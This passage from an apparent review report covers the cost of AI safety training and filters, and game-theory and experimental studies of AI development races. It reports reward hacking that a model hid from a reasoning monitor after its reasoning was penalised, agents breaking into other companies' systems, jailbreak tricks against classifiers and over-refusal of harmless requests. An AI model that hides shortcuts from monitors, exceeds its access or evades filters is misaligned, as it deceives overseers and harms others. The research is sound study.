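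| Lost capability | Test scores before and after safety training | Training happens once, but the model stays weaker for as long as it is in use |
| Extra computing when the model runs | Added computing per answer | With every answer |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Share of harmless requests that the system blocks | With every request |
| Staff and research computing | Salaries, contractors, experiments and testing | Once to develop a method, then again to test each new model |
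| Delay before release | Weeks between a finished model and its launch | Once per model |

### Early measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the simplest alignment methods in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put a 4,600-word prompt before each conversation, containing 14 invented exchanges with a well-behaved assistant. Small models did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt, presumably because it confused them. Large ones, with up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well as before. A long prompt uses computing power every time the model runs, so the team also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, which replaced that recurring use with one-off training.

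OpenAI trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model trains to score well with the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that this made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Such losses are called the alignment tax. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original type of training greatly reduced them, and people liked the answers just as much. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) later found that the tax grew as models scored better on human preferences. Of the remedies it compared, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between satisfying those preferences and keeping the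 model's earlier abilities.

### Lost capability in reasoning models

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and safety training can damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, which puts a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning about each harmful question. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

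| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end Nvidia chips, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost capability.

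SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24 is a rough measure, because the test has only 30 questions and the loss amounts to three of them. The results also varied between models. With SafeChain, a second model, DeepSeek32B, lost just 1 point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third, LIMO32B, lost 8 points and became no safer. The definition of harm was also broad, since one of the paper's examples is a request for a Spanish swear word.

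Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate step. Other researchers have since tried to avoid it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, is more cautious about generalising and recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

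How researchers define the tax affects what they find. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss, defines it in effect as

tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after).

For SafeChain, this gives 63.4 − 56.3 = 7.1 points. The formula never goes below zero, so a method that improved reasoning would get the same score as one that left it unchanged. It also measures only reasoning. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists other reported losses from alignment training, including less varied answers and confidence that matches accuracy less well. A novelist who wants ten different openings may notice the loss of variety even if every test score stays the same.

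Some recent methods appear to add little training time or have little effect on capabilities. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that adding an alignment step made fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) take about 3% longer, though in a small experiment on consumer graphics cards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts difficulty of implementation as part of the alignment tax. This seems right, because a busy engineering team may skip a technique that requires rebuilding its training process, even if the technique doesn't make the model less capable.

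### Filters on a running model

The best public figures on running costs come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The classifiers learn from examples that other models generate from a written list of allowed and forbidden topics.

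*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that the filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's own summary, of the same name, adds that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the filters reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

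In the paper's best-known result, human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly all the forbidden questions). That prototype refused far more often than the version with the low refusal rate.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a filter that read each answer together with the request that produced it, because attackers had learned to disguise answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The new filter caught more attacks but used 50% more computing than the old filters. The team then added a first check that needed little computing, so that only suspicious conversations reached the new filter.

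In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. For one open model, the team estimated that a probe uses about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate filter uses 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

| System | Computing, relative to the old filters | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
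|---|---|---|---|
| Old filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads both sides | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing the old filters used, not of the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new filters add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would probably be higher for a smaller model, because the second-stage filter would be larger relative to it.

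The other gains are less certain. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% from 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old filters refused 0.073% of requests, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old filters' rate they would have expected about four, so luck could explain some of the difference.

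Anthropic greatly cut the cost of an important safeguard in about a year, with no sign that it became weaker. Because Anthropic published the method, rivals can copy much of it without paying to repeat all the research.

But these filters mainly stop people from misusing a model. They would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, because no user had asked the agents to do that.

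### Staff time and delay

Companies publish much less about staff costs. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 2026 classifier paper has 29 authors and describes more than 1,700 hours of attacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends more than 90 pages on dangers ranging from weapons to loss of human control, and outside testers examined several of them. This work takes skilled people who could have worked on making models more capable, but none of these figures gives its total cost in dollars.

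Delay is even harder to measure from outside. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and the company published its account of the safety work on 13 October. Safety testing could explain all, some or none of those 13 days. A company might also be waiting for computing capacity or finishing the product, and much of the testing can happen while other work continues.

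### What the percentages could mean in money

A worked example can show which parts of the tax matter most commercially. The figures here are assumptions and describe no actual company.

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year and spends $4 billion on the computing to run them. A new model would bring in another $5 billion a year, or $3 billion after running costs at the same 40% of revenue. Safety testing delays the launch by four weeks, and the next model will replace this one on a fixed date, so the developer never recovers those weeks of sales. A rival launches during the delay, and customers who bring in 2% of existing revenue switch to it for a year.

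| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Filters at the 2025 overhead | 23.7% of $4 billion | $948 million a year |
| Filters at the 2026 overhead | 1% of $4 billion | $40 million a year |
| Refusing 0.05% of requests | 0.05% of $10 billion | $5 million a year |
| Four weeks without the new model | 4/52 of $3 billion | $231 million per launch |
| Customers who leave for a year | 60% of $200 million | $120 million per launch |

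Running the old filters costs much more than delay, but running the new ones for a year costs about as much as five days' delay. A developer with the new filters would save far more by testing faster than by removing them, so competition would probably put more pressure on the testing schedule than on the filters.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the delayed model were also retired four weeks later, most of the $231 million would disappear. If chips were scarce, the 23.7% overhead could cost more than the electricity and hardware behind it, because the same chips would produce only about 81% as many answers and the company might have to turn customers away. The refusal figure assumes that a blocked user loses one answer and carries on, but a research laboratory facing repeated refusals might cancel its contract.

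### When the tax is zero or negative

Alignment training can also make a model more useful. The original GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word on a web page, not to do what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained with RLHF to those of the original, which had 175 billion parameters. A company could therefore offer a product people liked better using a model less than 1% of the size. Measured by people's preferences, the alignment tax was large and negative, but it was positive on some standard tests, where the same kind of training lowered scores.

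*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, found that RLHF imposed "severe" taxes on small models but gave "alignment bonuses" to models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, the larger models did better than before on tests that gave them no examples and equally well on tests that gave a few. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code.

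Competition will lead companies to provide the kind of safety that also improves performance, because skipping it makes their product worse. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, has therefore suggested thinking of safety in a race as a residual, the part left after taking out this kind. Developers neglect only that part when they compete.

Ouyang and colleagues' results include an example of what Dafoe's definition excludes. On tasks where the model should use only the information it is given, such as summarising a document, RLHF cut the rate of made-up information from 41% to 21%, which directly benefits customers. Most customers gain nothing from a chemical weapons filter, which protects strangers, so the filter's cost is part of the residual.

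Many precautions fall partly into both groups. A developer has good reason to fix an agent that deletes its user's files, because it is a bad product. But an agent that breaks into someone else's server to finish a task sooner might look like a good product to the user, at least until the break-in leads to legal trouble.

A drawback of Dafoe's definition is that it makes it almost true by definition that competition neglects safety, since it counts only the part of safety that doesn't help a developer compete. The useful question is then how large that part is. Its size can change, because legal liability or customers' demands can make a precaution commercially worthwhile.

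The definition also affects how to read reports of negative taxes, which mostly cover helpfulness and harmlessness training combined. Anthropic found a tension between the two in its 2022 paper, so a gain from helpfulness training could hide a loss from harmlessness training. A developer that cared only about winning would try to keep the helpfulness training and drop the rest, so an overall gain doesn't show that the residual carries no tax.

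### A cheap gain that hid shortcuts

A safety measure can also seem to require little sacrifice because it doesn't work. During training, a model may earn its reward through a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, instead of doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models that reason in writing often mention the shortcut, which gives the developer a chance to catch it.

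*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, which looks like a large improvement for almost no money. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

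Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there were 100 hacks at the beginning and that their number rose in line with the signs of hacking, to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would miss about four times as many hacks.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, which means the penalty probably caused the change. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the numbers could be quite different at full scale.

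Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This restraint may slow the developer down, because it has to find shortcuts by checking the work itself, which usually takes longer than searching for suspicious words. In a race between developers, a team with a launch date might accept a 61% improvement without investigating further.

A developer may also lack the test that would reveal a problem. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for measuring such control did not exist yet.

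### The unknown cost of aligning much stronger systems

All these measurements concern systems whose work people can still check, at least with effort. RLHF needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Anthropic's filter tests need graders who can recognise when an attack has succeeded. A much stronger system might produce plans or code that no person could evaluate in a reasonable time. Its developer might need new alignment methods, or might have to limit what the system could do until someone had checked each important action. No developer has done this, so there are no measurements of what it would cost.

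Askell and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some of the researchers most worried about alignment expected the problem to be qualitatively different for extremely capable systems, a concern the team shared. They still thought aligning current models was the best place to start, partly because persistent failure would be a persuasive argument for more caution.

The early results were encouraging because the alignment tax was smaller for larger models. But safety training made Huang and colleagues' reasoning models much worse at reasoning, even though they had 32 billion parameters, more than the smaller of the two Anthropic models that gained a bonus in 2022. The kind of training evidently matters as well as the size of the model, and future systems will probably use kinds of training that these experiments did not cover.

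The low alignment tax of some current methods may even be a warning sign. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. If so, the tax may be low partly because the training changes so little. The evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is superficial.

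Added development time, Yudkowsky's original concern, may be the largest part of the cost for stronger systems. In the worked example, spending an extra year making sure a new model was safe would cost $3 billion in lost sales, not counting any customers who left. Cheaper filters would not reduce that loss, and a rival that did not wait would face no competition from the delayed model during that year.

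## When does competition lead developers to take less care?

A careful developer has a reason to test less if a rival can sell while it is still testing. How much less depends on how close the rival is, how much the developer minds losing, and who would suffer if something went wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this with game theory, which models each party as doing what is best for it given what the others do. In 2026 they also published experiments that put people and language models into simplified races.

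### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that later work on AI races often starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level *q*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *q*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its system works with probability *q* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *q*.

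A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *q*, the laggard can overtake only by going slightly below *q* − Δ. It has two options:

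- If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability *q*, so the laggard can expect *q*(1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, its own system works with probability just under *q* − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff.

The laggard is content to stay behind if *q*(1 − *e*) ≥ *q* − Δ, which simplifies to *q* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it goes up to that limit, or to 1 if the limit is higher:

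leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

This matches the formula in the paper. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety.

When *e* = 0.5, the leader does not raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 because the laggard would then overtake it. The laggard could expect almost 0.3 by overtaking, but only 0.25 by staying behind. If both teams were completely safe, the leader would still win and both would do better, with the leader getting 1 instead of 0.4 and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the laggard could then get almost 0.8 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, so an agreement to be completely safe would not last unless it was enforced. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach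 the dangerous outcome gradually, as each trims its precautions a little in response to the others.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model measures a lead by how much safety a rival would have to give up to close it, and nobody has measured a real company's lead that way. The more useful result is that the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams and on how much they mind losing to each other. A distant third team makes no difference as long as everyone knows how far behind it is.

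### More teams and more information

To work out the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that teams differ a lot in skill, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. They compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

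| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is known, the danger rises because adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead. At μ = 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

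The exception is in the middle row at μ = 4, where five teams are slightly safer than two. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

Competition is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers in 2013 as close to this situation, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. That description seems less true now that companies can compare their models on the same tests.

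Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two rival states, luck matters too, and the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in score)).

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 99.8% at *m* = 30. As *m* becomes very large, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

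Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety is more likely to change the winner. Decisiveness also determines whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. They may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

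They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, because developers then know what effort will achieve. That describes much of today's AI development, although unexpected research results still change the ranking of the leading companies. If AI races are decisive, publishing evidence that two developers are nearly tied could make both less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

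Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War races. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried a satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, the Americans had to guess at Soviet capabilities and believed they were far behind. They built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' 4. These cases show how information can speed up a race, but they are weaker evidence about care, since a larger or faster programme isn't necessarily more careless.

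The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once the path to a bomb was clearer, the American government spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, even though some of its scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness.

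In their original form, both models count only the winner's safety. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter too, the race became more dangerous, because each side bore less of the consequences of its own choice and could leave more of the safety work to the other. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related finding from the same line of work: a wide gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A long lead is therefore not always as safe as the simplest model suggests.

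### When the most reckless developer sets the pace

In the weakest-link games described earlier, nobody gained by being the least careful. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds a prize that stronger systems are more likely to win. Each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted system. If there is no catastrophe, a developer whose system has strength *x* wins with probability *x*^α divided by the sum of *x*^α across all developers. A higher α gives the strongest system a greater advantage.

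A developer with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival. In equilibrium, all developers are equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win determines the level of recklessness, regardless of what the careful developers prefer.

In Polborn's worked example, the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If the keenest of *N* developers gets *v* from winning, 0 from losing and −1 from a catastrophe, the risk in the safest equilibrium is

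1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)α*v*)].

For *v* = 0.1, which means that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, the formula gives:

| Number of developers | Risk at α = 3 | Risk at α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

At α = 30, a system 5% stronger than its only rival wins about 81% of the time, which is enough to push two developers to a 42% risk of catastrophe. If both want to win equally, each can expect a payoff of −0.39, compared with 0.05 if there were no risk. Both developers understand the danger and fear it far more than they want to win, but neither can reduce it alone. This is still the best available equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a developer gains nothing by keeping its own restrictions if everyone else drops all of theirs.

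Two developers are the worst case in this model, because with more rivals, loosening safety slightly is less likely to win the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, and the risk goes up.

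The models reach different results because they make different assumptions about rivals. In Polborn's model, every rival matches the most reckless one, so another competitor mainly makes victory less likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, another competitor may turn out to be close behind the leader. The number of companies is therefore a poor guide to danger, which depends more on whether a new company can challenge for the lead and whether it brings new resources or splits the existing ones.

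Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 5 if all goes well, every firm loses 10 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so every firm would prefer that nobody built the system. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −0.4 × 10 = −4. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it, although people who simply want the profits would behave the same way.

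In this model, giving each firm more money always speeds up the race. It can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each can afford more safety work as well as more speed, but it raises the risk when there are many.

### Safer methods can lead to more risk

A new safety technique may lead a developer to build or release something it otherwise would not have. Economists call this risk compensation. In the standard example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset much of the benefit of new car safety rules by driving more dangerously.

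It can happen even without a rival. Suppose a developer chooses the capability, *C*, of the system it releases, and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety work already done. The developer values a disaster at 0 and life without the system at 1, and each unit of capability adds 1 if there is no disaster. Its best choice is then *C* = *S* − 1, or no system if *S* is 1 or less. The last column assumes that capability above 3 adds no value.

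| Safety work | Capability chosen | Risk of disaster | Risk if capability stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 26% |

With too little safety work, the developer releases nothing and the risk is zero. More safety work makes release worthwhile, so the risk rises. It falls again only when the developer has no use for more capability and keeps the extra safety. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aircraft had stayed as dangerous as the first ones, very few people would have died in crashes, because hardly anyone would have flown. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from giving up that safety to fly more recklessly.

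In this example, the developer judges itself better off at every step, because it gets a more capable system in return for the extra risk. This becomes a problem when other people bear much of the risk and get less of the benefit.

Competition can lead developers to loosen their restrictions enough to cancel out the entire benefit of safety research. Polborn's formula for the risk has no term for how dangerous each step of loosening is. If researchers made every step half as dangerous, two developers at α = 30 would loosen their restrictions twice as far, and the risk would still be 42%. Safety research would lower the risk only once developers had no restrictions left to remove.

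This follows from the form Polborn chose for the example, and it doesn't mean that real safety research is useless. But a cheaper filter or a better training method may improve safety less than a test on a fixed model suggests. If an AI company uses the filter to release a more dangerous model sooner, the fair comparison is between the new model with the filter and the old model without it.

### Races with many rounds

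Real developers can also respond to what their rivals have just done. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race in which teams choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe teams pay a small cost and move one step. Unsafe teams skip this cost and move *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1, but a team that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

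Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have done well. Some players always acted safely, some always acted unsafely, and some started safely and then copied their rival's last move. In short races, where the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, the results depend on two thresholds.

Both thresholds come from comparing average earnings per round. If the whole prize is worth 1 per round at safe speed, two safe teams share it and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams reach the prize *s* times sooner and each avoid a setback with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*)/2 on average. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns *s*(1 − *p*) on average, while the safe team gets almost nothing.

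Everyone does better with safety when 1/2 is more than *s*(1 − *p*)/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For safe play to spread, it also has to do better when a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. Adding up the results against each, this requires 1/2 + 0 to be more than *s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*)/2, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. The table gives one example from each zone.

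| Setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 each | 0.6 each | 1.2 to 0 | Unsafe play, which also pays both teams more |
| 60% | 0.5 each | 0.3 each | 0.6 to 0 | Unsafe play, although both would gain from safety |
| 90% | 0.5 each | 0.075 each | 0.15 to 0 | Safe play |

Han and colleagues call the middle zone the dilemma zone. At a 60% risk, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two teams each earn 0.5 if both are safe, which is more than they earn if both are unsafe, but a lone unsafe team earns 0.6 and leaves its safe rival with nothing. Between 67% and 78%, a team facing a safe rival does better by also being safe, so the race becomes an assurance game. Unsafe play still spreads there because a team loses so much by being the only safe one.

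The paper concludes that rules against unsafe development help in the middle zone, are unnecessary above it and do harm below it, where they only slow useful progress. But that conclusion considers only the racers' welfare. In the basic model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk, and in the extension where the harm is shared, it is shared only among the racers.

Suppose each setback also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer. Unsafe development would then be better overall only when the risk was below about 17%, instead of 33%. If it harmed outsiders ten times as much, the limit would be about 3%. In a large part of what the paper calls the innovation zone, developers would want to go faster than the public should let them.

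Teams may also take less care when the race is short. In a long race, what they earn in each round counts for more relative to the final prize, and safe or conditional play can win at levels of risk where unsafe play would take over a short race. In simulations by Han and colleagues with a 60% risk, unsafe play dominated the short races but not the long ones. Companies that come to believe a decisive prize is only a few years away may therefore become less careful, even though the technology is no less dangerous than before.

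### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this kind of race into an online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of the 471 people they recruited, 338, in 172 pairs, provided usable data. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in that round, whatever the other player chose.

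A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both are always Safe | Expected points each if both are always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
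|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe could expect more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on their choices, although the researchers had predicted in advance that people would choose Safe more often. Their other advance prediction, that people's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices, also failed.

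The clearest other pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than one player copying the other. In an analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

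The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. People who were behind chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. That difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

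The rules also allow a simpler explanation than fear of falling behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe payments at no risk. A real company that is behind may also think it has little to lose if it expects to fail anyway, but its accidents can still hurt people.

A setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore tests whether people will endanger their own earnings to keep up with a rival, but not whether they will endanger strangers. Some people might take more care if others could be hurt, and some might take less if they didn't bear the losses themselves.

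Everyone in the study played against a rival, so it can't show how much competition added to Unsafe play. People might have chosen the faster, better-paid option even without one. The study supports the narrower conclusion that when two people are already racing, their Unsafe choices tend to go together, and a higher personal risk does surprisingly little to stop them.

### Language models in the same race

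AI companies increasingly use AI agents in their own research, so it is worth asking how the agents would play. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and collected 60 sequences of play from each. In the first five rounds they chose Unsafe this often:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
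| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Similar averages can hide different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100% at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. People varied much more among themselves than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of choices into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

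The share of Unsafe choices also rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious. If a company lets agents make development decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions might therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were much higher than its 54% against one rival, but the payoffs and prompt length also differed, so the extra rivals may not explain the increase.

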